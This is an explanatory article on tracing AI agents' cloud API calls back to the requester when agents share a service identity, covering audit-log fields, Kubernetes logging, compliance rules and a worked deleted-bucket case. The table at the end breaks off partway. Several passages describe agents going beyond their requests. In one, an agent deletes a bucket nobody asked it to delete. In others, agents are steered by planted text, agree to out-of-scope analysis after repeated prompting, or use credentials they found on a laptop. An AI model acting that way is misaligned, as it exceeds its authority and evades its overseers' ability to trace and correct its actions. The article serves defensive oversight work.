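# Attributing actions to the right principal when AI agents act through shared cloud service identities

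## Who stands behind a cloud API call

In computer security, attribution means establishing from records who was behind an action. Companies that rent computing from a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud run most of it through API calls, messages in which one program asks the provider to start a server, read a file or delete a database. The provider logs each call with the identity used to make it. This works tolerably when each identity belongs to one person, or to one program with a fixed job, but much less well for AI agents. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next step toward a goal that somebody has set. Many teams let several agents, working for several people, call the cloud under a single identity. The log then shows that identity, but often little about the people and agents behind it.

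### How software proves who it is

For each call, a provider uses authentication to establish which identity is calling and authorization to decide whether that identity may perform the requested action. A principal is anything a system can grant permissions to or attribute an action to, such as a person, a program or an account.

People sign in to user accounts with a password and usually a second factor, such as a prompt on a phone. A backup program that runs overnight can't respond to a prompt like that, so it gets a service account, which doesn't belong to any person. On Google Cloud, the account's name looks like an email address, such as nightly-backup@acme-data.iam.gserviceaccount.com, and that name appears in the log when the program makes an API call.

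A role, as AWS uses the word, is an identity with permissions but no password or permanent key of its own. A caller with the right to do so takes on the role, works under it for a while and then drops it. An engineer might spend most of the day under an ordinary account and take on a role called "database-admin" for the ten minutes it takes to repair a table. (Google and Microsoft use "role" for a bundle of permissions attached to an identity, which causes a fair amount of confusion.)

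An API key is simpler and cruder, just a long random string that a program sends with its call. A company that buys a mapping service receives a key and pastes it into its app's settings, and every call that carries the string then counts as the company's.

Temporary credentials exist largely because permanent keys leak. When a program assumes an AWS role, AWS issues it an identifier, a secret and a session token, valid for one hour by default. The program uses the secret to compute a signature over each call but never sends the secret itself. AWS repeats the computation and compares the results. A role session is the period for which a set of these credentials is valid, and one role can have many sessions open at once.

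Signed tokens carry more information. When an employee signs in, the company's login service can return a token, a small piece of data containing statements called claims. For example, the claims can identify the user as Ana, name the login service that issued the token, and set its expiry at three o'clock. The service that receives the token checks the login service's signature, which won't match if even one character of a claim has been changed.

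Service accounts, roles and API keys are all service identities, which are non-human accounts that software uses to authenticate. The provider's audit log, such as AWS CloudTrail, lists the calls each identity makes, with the time, action and resource. For example, an entry for a backup program might show that its service account wrote to a named file at 02:00.

The provider can verify that the caller had a valid key or token, but it can only infer who the caller was. That inference is safe only if the secret stayed with a single holder. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post on agent identity from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says that static API keys and bearer tokens do not prove identity, because any person or program that gets hold of one can use it. The signature on a bearer token shows that the issuer wrote the claims, but someone other than Ana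 could still send a token whose claims describe her.

### Why agents end up sharing an identity

A shared identity is a service identity that more than one agent uses, or that one agent uses for more than one requester. The requester is the person whose request started the work, or a scheduled job that a person set up. So even a company with one agent that has its own role has a shared identity if two people can give that agent work.

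Teams usually share credentials because it is faster to use one that already reaches the right systems than to request a new one from another department. Control Institute's *AI Agent Identity vs. Shared API Keys*, a guide for IT governance teams, describes the existing credential as the fastest option because it works the same day and nobody has to open a ticket. Okta's *AI agents are not service accounts* (2026) suggests that many teams never consciously made the choice: somebody put a service account or a shared key in a configuration file, the demonstration ran cleanly, and the project shipped. Okta sells identity software and has an interest in this diagnosis, but NIST, which sells no such product, also says long-lived keys are often the fastest way to get an agent going.

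*An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) uses a hypothetical procurement assistant to show how this shortcut can go wrong. The assistant's team is on a tight deadline and reuses a service account that already has broad purchasing rights. Two weeks later, auditors find orders outside policy, contracts renewed at outdated prices and altered supplier bank details. The evidence consists of chat traces, prompt fragments and tool logs, none of which is enough by itself to establish clearly what happened.

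Another reason is the number of secrets. A useful business agent tends to call many services, and each requires its own credential. *Enterprises* (Chehab, 2026) describes a sales and marketing agent at Postman, a company that makes tools for building and testing APIs, which needs 16 credentials for 12 providers. Three copies of that agent that shared no credentials would need 48, and someone has to store, replace and eventually revoke every one. Secrets also spread: Chehab cites a finding by the security company GitGuardian that a live secret sits in eight places on the same machine on average. The post promotes a Postman product for this problem, but the burden is real, and a platform team has a practical reason to prefer one key to 48.

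Some tools accept only one key. A connector between an agent and, say, a billing service often reads a single key from its settings when it starts and uses that key for everything, so Ana's and Ben's requests look the same when they reach the billing service. A second key doesn't always give tighter control, because most vendors' APIs don't offer fine-grained permissions, according to Chehab, and the new key may reach everything the old one did. The company would gain a second name in the log, but few teams on a deadline will do the extra work for that.

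Some people give the agent their own login instead of using a service identity. This produces the opposite error, because the log names the person and omits the agent. NIST treats this as a serious problem for non-repudiation, the property that someone who took an action can't later plausibly deny it. A person who shares a login with an agent can always claim that the agent did it.

### How common it is

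*AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a Postman survey of nearly 9,000 developers, architects and executives. A quarter of the organizations already had agents calling their APIs in production. About three in ten respondents let agents use the same credentials as any other API client, about a third had given every agent its own identity, and about four in ten had not worked out how credentials and identity should work for agents.

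The three-in-ten figure counts only agents that log in with the credentials of ordinary scripts and apps. A company could truthfully say it doesn't do this even if ten of its agents shared one key made specially for agents, or if its one agent served two hundred employees. Both are cases of shared identity, so the survey probably misses much of the sharing that matters for attribution. But three in ten is also more than the quarter with agents in production, so unless the two figures are percentages of different groups, some of these answers must describe pilots and experiments, where a muddled log does less harm.

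Postman asked respondents how "API-first" their companies were, meaning whether they design an API before the software around it. API-first companies were more likely to keep an inventory of their agents, name an owner for each and give each its own identity. But 43.2% of them also let agents use ordinary shared credentials, compared with 23.0% of companies that weren't API-first at all. Pogorelec attributes this to API-first companies running many more agents, which seems reasonable, since a company can set up some agents properly and still give others a shared key. Postman's researchers caution that the survey shows only a correlation, and that the API-first group leans toward executives and directors, who may not know what their teams do from day to day.

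Fewer than a quarter of the companies keep a list of the agents they run, and 9% have a process for retiring them. At most of the companies without a list, an investigator would first have to find out which agents existed on the day in question.

AWS describes this situation in its maturity levels for agent identity. A company below the "emerging" level has broad permissions, long-lived credentials and audit trails that don't clearly distinguish agents' actions from people's. It reaches "emerging" when each agent has a dedicated role.

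### The deleted bucket

In a hypothetical incident, a company runs three agents under one AWS role, "agents-prod". Two are instances of the same clean-up agent, started from the same configuration. The third is a migration agent, which moves data between storage systems. The clean-up instances also accept work from other agents.

At 13:30 on a Tuesday, Ben asks the migration agent to copy the bucket "finance-exports" to a new archive and then empty the bucket. (A bucket is a named container for files.) The company requires a second person to approve emptying a bucket, and Carla approves Ben's request at 13:45. At 13:50 Ana, who doesn't know about the migration, asks the first clean-up instance to delete old exports from the finance team's storage, including some in "finance-exports".

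At 14:07 the bucket itself disappears. The audit log shows that "agents-prod" deleted the bucket "finance-exports".

Ana wanted old files deleted and Ben wanted the bucket emptied, but neither asked for the bucket itself to be deleted. AWS won't delete a bucket that still has files in it, so something had emptied this one first. The first clean-up instance may have removed the last old export and then deleted the empty bucket. The migration agent may have finished copying, emptied the bucket and deleted it as a leftover. Or the migration agent may have asked the second clean-up instance to empty the bucket, and that instance went further and deleted it. The caller, the action and the bucket are the same in all three cases.

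An investigator has five questions to answer:

1. Who asked? Here the candidates are Ana and Ben. Had a nightly schedule started the work, the answer would be the schedule and the person who set it up.
2. Which agent instance acted? "The clean-up agent" won't do, because two copies were running with different instructions.
3. For which task? Ben may have had three migrations under way that afternoon, so his name alone doesn't identify the piece of work that led to the deletion.
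4. Who approved? Carla approved something at 13:45. It remains to establish whether her approval belongs to this call. If the deletion came out of Ana's request, nobody approved it.
5. Which credential was used? "agents-prod" is the name of a role, and several sets of temporary credentials for that role may have been valid at 14:07.

The last question tests whether one of the three agents made the call at all, which the other four assume. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP01 Implement strong authentication for agent identities* warns that shared API keys leave enough ambiguity for someone to impersonate an agent. Stolen temporary credentials allow the same thing until they expire. If a contractor had copied a valid set from a configuration file that morning and used it to make the call, the entry could still show "agents-prod", and the investigator would be choosing between Ana and Ben when neither was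 behind the call.

One answer can help establish another. If every instance had its own credentials, the second answer would follow from the fifth. But no single answer determines all the others. The investigator may know that the second clean-up instance made the call and still not know whether it was working for Ben.

### Permission and intent

Attribution is easy to confuse with two neighbouring matters. Authorization concerns whether the rules permitted the call. Intent concerns whether anybody wanted the result.

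The log is good evidence of what the shared role was authorized to do. The bucket is gone, so the provider checked the permissions of "agents-prod" and found that the role could delete buckets. That doesn't show whether Ana or Ben had that permission themselves. Quite possibly, neither could have deleted "finance-exports" from their own account, and the shared role gave their requests a permission they lacked. Carla's approval doesn't make up for any missing permission, since she agreed to the deletion of an empty bucket and the provider didn't check for her approval.

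Intent differs from the other two more often with agents than with ordinary software. A backup script follows its code, but an agent interprets its instructions, and NIST warns that agents with broad instructions and broad access may take unexpected routes to a goal and delete entire datasets on the way. Outsiders can also steer agents because, as Okta points out, an agent's judgment responds to whatever text it reads. A sentence planted in a file could therefore have prompted the deletion. In that case, Ben might be the requester, with Carla's approval properly on record, but none of the five answers would identify the person who wanted the bucket deleted.

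An AI agent's language model can also agree to an action that the agent's permissions forbid, as in a test that Okta describes. The agent had read-only access to a production server for a security investigation. The model reliably refused requests to read the system's password file, but after a few attempts it agreed to analyze a map of a running program's memory, which was also outside what the agent was supposed to examine. The server's access policy blocked the command. The policy used a list of commands, so its decision didn't depend on what the model thought it was doing or what the user intended.

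## What cloud audit logs record and what they leave out

The entry for "finance-exports" shows a role because AWS received only the role's credentials, but the company's systems had Ben's name when he typed his request at 13:30. His name could have been lost if the migration agent passed the last step to the second clean-up instance, which then deleted the bucket.

### Ben's request, hop by hop

Ben signs in to a chat application through the company's login service and types his request. The application has the time and text of the request, a conversation number, and a token with Ben's name in its claims. It also has Carla's approval, which she gave by clicking a button at 13:45.

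The application sends the text and the conversation number to the migration agent but keeps the token, which is sensible because someone else could easily use a bearer token. From here on, though, Ben's name is passed along only if somebody happened to write it in the text.

The migration agent is the orchestrating agent, the one that splits up the work and gives parts of it to others. It has the conversation number and its own run number. When it reaches the last step, it sends the clean-up instance, now its sub-agent, a short instruction to empty "finance-exports". The sub-agent can probably tell that the instruction came from the migration agent, but it doesn't receive the conversation number or the approval. The instruction might include the words "Carla approved this", but a language model wrote them, so they are not proof of approval.

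The sub-agent can delete things only through a tool server, a program that performs operations such as "delete a bucket" when an agent requests them. Many tool servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The sub-agent sends the names of the operation and the bucket, but no run number. All three of the company's agents connect to the same tool server in the same way, so the server can't distinguish between the two clean-up instances.

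Commercial products can also lose the user's name at this point. Ellin (2026), in *When AI Agents Call AWS, Who Does AWS Think They Are?*, describes Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, an AWS service with a gateway that passes agents' tool calls to small programs called Lambda functions. A company can configure the gateway to check a signed token naming the user on every call. The gateway drops the token after checking it, so the function can identify AgentCore as its caller but not the user behind the call, and the audit log shows the function's role.

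Ellin's post appeared on the blog of Teleport, which sells the software that issues the tokens in the example. Ellin proposes a short extra program that copies the user's name into the function's arguments, and concludes that the AWS log will then record the user. The code in the post doesn't achieve this, because a function that receives the user's name as an argument still signs its calls to AWS with its own role, unless it also obtains credentials that carry the name.

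In the deleted-bucket case, the tool server requests temporary credentials for "agents-prod" from AWS. AWS authenticates the tool server, not the agent behind it. The session name is a label the tool server chooses, and here it is always "tool-server". The tool server uses these credentials for every call it receives for an hour, so Ana's and Ben's deletions run under the same role session.

Finally, the storage service, Amazon S3, receives a signed request to delete a bucket and records the role, the session and a network address. Cantina, a security company, says the link between the user who started the work and the action that followed can be lost at every hop. Although nothing malfunctioned here, Ben's name and Carla's approval were lost when the chat application called the migration agent, and the clean-up instance's run number was lost when the instance called the tool server.

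### The CloudTrail record

These are the parts of the AWS record that bear on attribution, with invented values:

```
"eventTime": "2026-11-10T14:07:12Z",
"eventName": "DeleteBucket",
"userIdentity": {
  "type": "AssumedRole",
  "principalId": "AROAEXAMPLEROLE:tool-server",
  "accessKeyId": "ASIAEXAMPLEKEY",
  "sessionContext": {
    "sessionIssuer": {
      "type": "Role",
      "userName": "agents-prod"
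    },
    "attributes": {
      "creationDate": "2026-11-10T13:12:40Z",
      "mfaAuthenticated": "false"
    }
  }
},
"sourceIPAddress": "203.0.113.20",
"userAgent": "aws-sdk-java",
"requestParameters": { "bucketName": "finance-exports" }
```

AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element* defines the fields in the middle block. The `type` value "AssumedRole" means that the caller used temporary credentials for a role, not the account's master login or a permanent key. It doesn't distinguish people from programs, because an engineer who assumes the "agents-prod" role produces the same value as an agent.

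The `principalId` consists of the role's internal identifier, a colon, and a session name, which the caller chooses. A tool server could set the session name to something useful, such as a run number, but a constant like "tool-server" adds almost no information beyond the role's name.

For a role session, AWS defines `sessionIssuer` as the role itself, so the field only repeats "agents-prod" and doesn't identify who opened the session, as its name might suggest. To find that out, the investigator has to look up the separate record of the AssumeRole call made at 13:12. The caller in that record is the tool server, so the investigator can trace the action only one step further back.

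The `accessKeyId` identifies the set of temporary credentials without revealing the secret. It is the most useful field in the record for the fifth question, because it distinguishes this session from every other session of the same role. It doesn't show who held the credentials, since a stolen copy would produce the same ID. AWS also warns that the field may be missing or empty for security reasons. The `creationDate` shows when the session began. This session began before Ana or Ben had asked for anything, so the date doesn't point to either of them. The "false" under `mfaAuthenticated` means nobody used a second factor, which is normal for software.

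AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events* covers the remaining fields, which are outside the identity block. `sourceIPAddress` is the address the request came from. Every agent's calls leave through the tool server, so the address can't separate one agent from another. It is more useful for detecting stolen credentials, because an unfamiliar address would be the first sign that none of the three agents made the call.

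`userAgent` is an old term for the software that sends a request, and it does not refer to AI agents. Here the value names AWS's programming library for Java. The calling software supplies this value and can set it to anything.

`requestParameters` contains what the caller sent, here the bucket name. The DeleteBucket operation has no parameter for a reason or a task, so an agent can't include either in the request. The full record also has a request ID, which AWS generates and returns to the caller. A tool server that saved those IDs with its own notes could later find the matching AWS records, but this one didn't save them.

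The default record identifies the credential fairly well but doesn't show the requester, the agent instance, the task or the approval. CloudTrail has optional fields that can name a person, such as `sourceIdentity` and `onBehalfOf`, but a plain role session like this one doesn't include them. AWS can also add the labels ("tags") that a company has attached to its roles and resources, but only in a separate kind of log storage that the company has to configure, not in ordinary CloudTrail logs. Records about deleted resources don't get the resource's tags, so even if the finance team had tagged the bucket with an owner, the tag would be missing from the record of its deletion.

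### Why a permanent key is worse

Some agents sign their calls with a permanent access key instead. The record then has the type "IAMUser", a user name and possibly the key's ID. It has no `sessionContext`, session name or start time, because there was no session.

Permanent keys make an investigation harder than temporary ones. A temporary key's ID narrows the search to one session, while a permanent key's ID covers every program that has received a copy since the key was created. A role session also leaves an AssumeRole record showing who obtained the credentials. The nearest equivalent for a permanent key is the record of its creation, which may be years old, and CloudTrail's built-in history goes back only 90 days.

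Google Cloud's logs have the same weakness. In the sample records from Google Cloud's *Example logs for service accounts*, the entry for creating a key identifies the user who created it, but later entries for calls made with the key identify only the service account and the key, not a user. The creator may have given the key to another team, so their identity is only a starting point for finding out who made a call.

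A company gets these benefits only if it opens sessions often and for different purposes. If a tool server opens one session an hour and uses it for everybody, that session is much like a permanent key whose ID changes every hour. A thief would have less time to use it, but Ana's and Ben's actions would be just as hard to tell apart as with a permanent key.

### Calls that leave no record

Records of the file deletions that emptied the bucket might show what happened. If only old exports were deleted before 14:00, that would fit Ana's request; if everything was deleted right after the copy finished, that would fit Ben's.

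According to AWS's *Amazon S3 CloudTrail events*, CloudTrail by default logs calls that concern a whole bucket, including its deletion, but not requests to the objects (files) inside, which AWS calls data events. Trails, the logs a company sets up for long-term storage, leave out data events unless the company turns them on, and AWS charges extra for them, according to its *Logging data events*. Busy storage can produce a great many data events, so the default saves money. But if someone empties a bucket and then deletes it, the company will have a record of the deletion without any record of how the bucket was emptied.

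Reads are a bigger problem than deletions because they are harder to notice. Someone will eventually notice that a bucket is missing. But if an agent read the finance team's files and sent them to the wrong place, no files would be missing, and CloudTrail would have no record of the reads unless data events were enabled.

Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview* similarly separates Admin Activity logs, which record changes to resources and which customers can't switch off, from Data Access logs, which record reads of configuration and reads and writes of customers' data. Data Access logs are off by default for every service except BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, because they can be very large. Google's MCP servers, which let agents operate its cloud services, write their audit logs in the Data Access category. A company that has never changed the setting therefore has no audit record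 of the tool calls its agents make to these servers, though it may still have an Admin Activity entry for a change that resulted from a call.

Even when Data Access logs are switched on, an investigator may not be able to read them. In Google Cloud's standard set-up, the ordinary permission to view logs doesn't cover them, and the investigator needs a second, more restricted permission.

### Google Cloud and Azure

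For logged calls, Google records more about the caller than AWS does by default. Google Cloud's format reference, *AuditLog*, lists a `principalEmail` field, which for an agent would usually contain a service account's address. If one identity has used short-lived credentials to act as another, which Google calls impersonation, `serviceAccountDelegationInfo` lists the identities behind the service account in order. In Google Cloud's example, a user obtains credentials for a service account and uses them to create a messaging channel, and a single log entry contains the identities of both the account and the user. On AWS, an investigator would need two records to identify both.

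The field also works for callers from outside Google. Mitiga, a cloud security company, shows how to use it to trace a service account's actions back to an identity in another company's cloud.

However, the field covers only direct exchanges of credentials. If the company in the example ran on Google Cloud, the tool server would impersonate the shared service account, so the field would name the tool server's account. Ben would appear there only if his login had been used to obtain the credentials, but the chat application never passed his login on.

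Google has had a version of this problem with its own automation. Its service agents (again, not AI agents) are accounts that carry out jobs for customers, and Google Cloud acknowledges that their log entries can make it hard to tell whom they were acting for and why. Some service agents now record who created the job and the job's ID in another field, `serviceDelegationHistory`, which comes close to answering the first and third questions. But the field describes work inside Google's services, and a customer's agent doesn't get such an entry just by calling the API.

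Google Cloud's audit log format also has a `callerAgent` field for information "set when the caller is an agent". In October 2026, Google Cloud's reference listed no fields within its type, so it appears to be reserved for later use. The same reference warns that the user-agent text is unauthenticated, and the same caution applies to AWS's user-agent field.

Microsoft splits this information between two services. Azure's activity log records changes to resources and lists the "caller" as either a person's sign-in name or the identifier of a service principal, Microsoft's term for an application's account. Microsoft Entra, the company's identity service, logs sign-ins and lists those of applications separately from those of people. Agents that share a service principal all appear as that service principal in both logs. The activity log leaves out reads, and customers have to turn on additional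 logs to record operations on individual files in Azure storage.

### Kubernetes and the Kubo case

Many companies run their agents on Kubernetes, a system that manages programs across a group of machines. Kubernetes has its own API, service accounts and audit log, separate from the cloud provider's. When a program calls the Kubernetes API, the audit log records which service account it used.

Kubo's *We Couldn't Reconstruct What an AI Agent Did to Our Kubernetes API* (2026) is a rare first-hand account of attribution failing. The team had just started running an AI agent on K3s, a small version of Kubernetes, and saw signs that it had done something to the cluster. They needed to know whether it had changed a configuration by mistake, but the audit log showed only that a certain service account had called the API at a certain time.

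The team found two causes, one of which was the level of detail in the audit log. Kubernetes has four audit levels: "None" records nothing, "Metadata" records the caller, time, resource and action, "Request" adds the content of the request, and "RequestResponse" adds the reply as well. According to Kubo, many clusters run at close to "Metadata" to save on storage. An entry at that level can show that the agent updated a program's settings but not which setting it changed or to what value. The team could have filled the gap from a human operator's work notes, but the agent sent one call after another and left no such notes.

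The other cause was a shared identity. The team had run several agent tasks under the same service account or a reused token, so every task appeared in the log under one name.

The first cause can be fixed by raising the audit level to "RequestResponse", and Kubo points to a procedure for this from Rancher, a cluster management tool. This would have shown the team what changed, which was their most urgent question, but every entry would still have carried the same name. To tell the agents apart, Qovery, a deployment software company whose analysis Kubo cites, recommends giving each agent its own service account with short-lived tokens. The accounts have to be set up beforehand because, as Qovery's analysis puts it, "identity cannot be retro-fitted onto audit events that were already written."

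Kubo also complained that the log didn't show what the agent was trying to achieve or how it had arrived at the operation. No audit level would record that, because the agent doesn't send its reasoning to the Kubernetes API.

Ben Naim (2026), in *What to Log for AI Agent Activity*, goes further, arguing that the Kubernetes audit log can prove that the system started an agent but not what the agent did. This is too strong for an agent that changes the cluster itself, as Kubo's may have done, because such a change is an API request and the log can record it in full. But Ben Naim, who works for the Kubernetes security company ARMO, is right about actions that bypass the Kubernetes API, such as calling a language model or using a tool inside the agent's own container. If the clean-up agent ran on Kubernetes and deleted a bucket on AWS, the Kubernetes log would not record the deletion.

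### When the agent uses a person's login

When an agent works under a person's own login, the log can record an action under the name of someone who didn't know about it. In an example from hoop.dev's *An agent changed production. The audit log blamed a person*, a row in a production database changes at 2 a.m., and every action in the past hour is logged under the name of an engineer who was asleep. She had started an agent on Friday afternoon and left it running under her database login, so her queries and the agent's look the same in the log.

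This often happens without anyone deciding on it, because a coding agent on a developer's laptop can use whatever logins it finds there. Smith (2026), in *Your Coding Agent Found Your AWS Credentials*, reports a case from an early customer deployment at HYPR, an identity software company. An engineer was doing design work with an agent that needed details of the company's AWS environment. The engineer had already signed in to AWS's command-line tool, and the agent used those credentials.

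According to Auth0, the same confusion arises when an agent receives a token issued in the user's name, because a conventional log can make the agent's actions look like the user's. hoop.dev, HYPR and Auth0 all sell remedies for this, and their examples don't show how often it happens, but the mechanism follows directly from how authentication works.

A personal login has advantages over a shared role. If Ana had lent the clean-up agent her own AWS login, the log would at least lead the investigator to Ana, and the agent would have had no permissions that she lacked.

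When a log records an agent's action under the name "Ana", the danger is that the entry looks complete. Readers have no reason to look further, and Ana then has to prove that she didn't take the action herself. If the entry reads "agents-prod" instead, readers can see that a person's name is missing and will look for it.

Some platforms avoid the problem for agents they run themselves. Cantina notes that GitHub lets the owners of a company account filter the audit log for events by its Copilot agent and list recent agent sessions by user. GitHub can do this because it starts each session and knows which user and agent are involved. It doesn't have this information when an agent on a laptop uses a developer's personal access token.

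### What audit standards ask for

Control AU-3 in Revision 5 of NIST Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security controls for US government systems, lists what an audit record should contain: the type of event, when and where it happened, its source and outcome, and the identity of any individuals, subjects or objects involved. The CloudTrail record covers most of this. Whether it meets the identity requirement depends largely on the word "subjects", which in NIST's usage includes programs and devices as well as people. A company could argue that "agents-prod" is the subject and that the record is complete, but an auditor could reply that Ben was an individual involved in the event.

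A related control, AU-10, is harder to satisfy. It requires irrefutable evidence that an individual, or a process acting on an individual's behalf, performed certain actions, which the organization chooses. If the company had included the deletion of financial data among them, a log entry that could belong to Ana, Ben or a thief would not meet the requirement.

Requirement 8.2.2 of PCI DSS 4.0.1, the payment card industry's security standard, allows shared accounts only as an exception. The company must limit how long people use the account, document a business reason, get management's approval and confirm each user's identity before giving access. It must also be able to attribute every action to an individual user. If "finance-exports" held card data and this requirement applied to "agents-prod", the company would fail to meet the last condition.

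Whether it applies is less certain, because the standard treats system and application accounts separately. Requirement 8.6.1 imposes nearly the same conditions on those accounts, including attribution to an individual, but only where someone can use the account for interactive login. Nobody signs in to "agents-prod" by hand, but Ben can type a sentence into a chat window and have the account act on it within minutes, which is much closer to interactive use than a nightly backup is. The requirement's wording doesn't settle whether this counts as interactive login, so a company that handles card data would do well to ask its assessor before an incident.

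## Why matching logs afterwards cannot settle who was behind an action

A company whose audit log shows only "agents-prod" will usually try to identify who was behind an action by matching it to requests in other logs. The chat application recorded Ben's request at 13:30 and Ana's at 13:50, and AWS recorded the deletion at 14:07, so an investigator can look for the request that best fits the deletion. This often produces a plausible answer, but the records can't show that it is the right one.

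*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "attribution gap" for calls that pass authentication but that nobody can trace to a task a person authorized. It describes such calls as more dangerous than unauthenticated ones, because the credential is valid and nothing looks wrong. It cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which 28% of organizations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person in all their environments, and suggests that this ability may be missing in about three-quarters of deployments. That estimate goes too far, because an organization that can trace actions in four of its five environments isn't counted in the 28%.

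Surapani and colleagues describe several reasons for the gap. Agents running at the same time leave records in different systems and formats, and some of those records may expire before anyone needs them. A company can fix both problems with better search tools and longer storage. But agents may also drop or shorten the task description as they pass it on, and if that happened before the call, the company has nothing to search for.

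### Two histories with the same log

Suppose the company had turned on data events, so that AWS also logged what happened to the files. The last six calls by "agents-prod" on the bucket might look like this:

| Event | Time | Call |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:05:02 | List the files in "finance-exports" |
| 2 | 14:05:09 | Delete the January export |
| 3 | 14:05:10 | Delete the February export |
| 4 | 14:06:40 | List the files in "finance-exports" |
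| 5 | 14:06:48 | Delete the March export |
| 6 | 14:07:12 | Delete the bucket |

In one history, the first clean-up instance makes calls 1 to 3 for Ana, who wanted old exports deleted. The migration agent then finishes copying for Ben, lists what is left, deletes the March export and removes the empty bucket.

In the other, calls 1 to 3 are Ben's. The second clean-up instance starts emptying the bucket for him but stops because the copy of the March export isn't finished. The first clean-up instance then lists the files for Ana, deletes the March export, which it treats as old, finds the bucket empty and removes it. Every call has the same time, caller and content as before, so the two logs are identical, even though a different person's request led to the bucket being deleted.

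The same thing can happen with any log of this kind. To prove this, let *E* be the set of logged events, and let *a* be the attributes of each event, such as its caller, time and action. Let *C* be the set of causal links, which are pairs of events where the first led to the second, as the listing in event 1 led to the deletion in event 2. Let *D* be the set of delegations, each a grant of authority from a requester to an agent for a task. Here *D* consists of Ana's request and Ben's. Let *R* be the relation that pairs each delegation with the events carried out under it. An investigator wants to find *R* but has only *E*, *C* and *a*.

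*R* is not identifiable from *E*, *C* and *a*, meaning that at least two different versions of *R* produce exactly the same log. Any log with two or more events can be split between Ana's delegation and Ben's in more than one way. Changing the split changes *R* but not *E*, *C* or *a*, because none of them depends on *R*. If each requester accounts for at least one of the six events above, there are 2⁶ − 2 = 62 possible splits, all with the same log.

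The proof is easy because its conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption that no logged field encodes the delegation. If the session name on events 4 to 6 had contained the number of Ben's task, the attributes would differ between the two histories and we could use the log to tell them apart. So attribution is possible if some component, such as a gateway between the agents and their tools, records the delegation at the time of the call.

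The 62 splits are also not equally likely. The proof doesn't use Ana's and Ben's requests, but an investigator who reads them can discard most of the splits as absurd. Both histories above remain plausible, however, because in each the agents only slightly overdo what someone had told them to do.

Matching logs also cannot show whether anyone broke the company's rule that a second person must approve emptying a bucket. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Auditable Agents* that if a rule depends on a field missing from every relevant record, a check of the rule can only return "undecidable", not "complied" or "violated". Logging more events with the same fields doesn't help. Here, the records lack a field linking Carla's approval to any of the deletions.

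### Cause and authority

One possible fix is to log which events led to which, as distributed tracing does for ordinary software. W3C, the web standards body, describes distributed tracing as tracking how a single interaction was processed across several services. The first service gives the request a trace ID, each later service passes the ID on, and the records that share it form one trace.

A trace of the six events might show that event 1 led to events 2 and 3, and that event 4 led to events 5 and 6. Both histories fit this trace, because it separates the two pieces of work but doesn't show who was behind each one.

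Actions can share an authority without being causally connected, and vice versa. Ben's one request might lead to a copy on Tuesday, a scheduled check on Wednesday and a deletion on Thursday. All three happen on Ben's authority, but each has a separate trace. Or a clean-up instance might take Ana's and Ben's requests together, list the bucket once and then delete files for both. The listing leads to every deletion, but some deletions are on Ana's authority and some on Ben's.

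Text can also cause an agent to act. For this reason, Surapani and colleagues use two separate graphs, one showing who passed authority to whom and the other showing where content came from and where it could flow. Someone who planted an instruction in a file would appear only in the content graph, because they had no authority to pass on.

A trace can carry extra information along with its ID. This information is called "baggage" in OpenTelemetry, a widely used open-source tracing framework, and the chat application could put Ben's task number in it. But baggage doesn't appear in logs unless a program copies it there, and it has no built-in integrity check, so a program that receives Ben's task number can't verify that the chat application supplied it. AWS's list of CloudTrail fields also doesn't include one for a trace ID or baggage. Ben's task number could therefore reach the tool server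 and still be missing from the record of the deletion.

### Time windows, sessions and retries

Without a delegation field, investigators have to group events some other way, most obviously by time. They might treat consecutive calls by the same caller as one task unless the gap between them exceeds some limit. The six events form five groups with a limit of five seconds, two with 30 seconds, and one with two minutes. Each of these limits is reasonable, and there is nothing in the log to justify choosing one over another.

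CloudTrail's timestamps are also too coarse to separate calls made close together. The sample records in AWS's *Understanding CloudTrail events* give times to the whole second, and AWS warns that events appear in the log files in no particular order. Each timestamp marks when the call completed, so a slow call can have a later timestamp than a quick one that started after it. If two agents each make several calls a second, an investigator may not even be able to put the calls in order.

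Time limits separate tasks by the pauses between them, but there may be no pause when Ana's and Ben's tasks run at the same time. A short limit then splits each task into pieces, and a long one merges the two tasks.

Retries cause the opposite problem by creating long pauses within a task. Suppose the migration agent tries to delete the bucket, AWS refuses because it still contains a file, and the agent works on something else for twenty minutes before trying again. Both attempts belong to Ben's task, but most time limits would separate them, and the second attempt may well have a new trace ID. Agents also vary their steps between runs, even with the same instruction, so the investigator can't look for a familiar sequence.

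Session identifiers can be too broad or too narrow. The role session in the AWS record covers everything the tool server did for everyone over an hour. An agent framework's session IDs are narrower, but a sub-agent usually gets a new one. Unless a program records that the migration agent's session started the clean-up instance's session, the investigator has no record linking these two parts of Ben's task.

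### A test on synthetic logs

A 2026 simulation gives some idea of how badly these methods can fail. The researchers had designed a gateway that attaches a delegation ID to every tool call, and they wanted to know how well an investigator could attribute actions without it. They simulated 10,000 users and 100,000 agents. Between 10% and 40% of the users had two or more delegations running at once, and 60% to 80% of the events had trace identifiers.

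They ran three workflows 3,000 times each. In the first, an agent read from several tools in parallel and then combined the results. In the second, agents started sub-agents and passed authority on to them. In the third, agents worked by trial and error, with many retries.

The researchers compared three ways of grouping the events:

- **Trace only** grouped events by trace ID. For events without one it used a session or task ID, and if there was none, it left the event on its own.
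- **Time window** grouped events that were close in time. The researchers tried 5 seconds, 30 seconds and 2 minutes, and reported the best result for each workflow.
- **Combined** started from the trace and session groups and merged them using time, user, agent instance and tool. This was meant to resemble what security teams do today.

They measured ambiguity, which is how many ways of dividing the events among delegations fit the log (1 is ideal), and recall, which is the share of a delegation's events that the method found.

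| Workflow | Method | Ambiguity: median (95th percentile) | Recall: median (5th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel work | Trace only | 1 (2) | 0.06 (0.03) |
| Parallel work | Time window | 169 (314) | 1 (0.79) |
| Parallel work | Combined | 1,543 (1,543) | 1 (1) |
| Sub-agents | Trace only | 1 (1) | 1 (0.50) |
| Sub-agents | Time window | 10,856 (12,379) | 1 (1) |
| Sub-agents | Combined | 107,718 (107,718) | 1 (1) |
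| Retries | Trace only | 1 (2) | 0.04 (0.03) |
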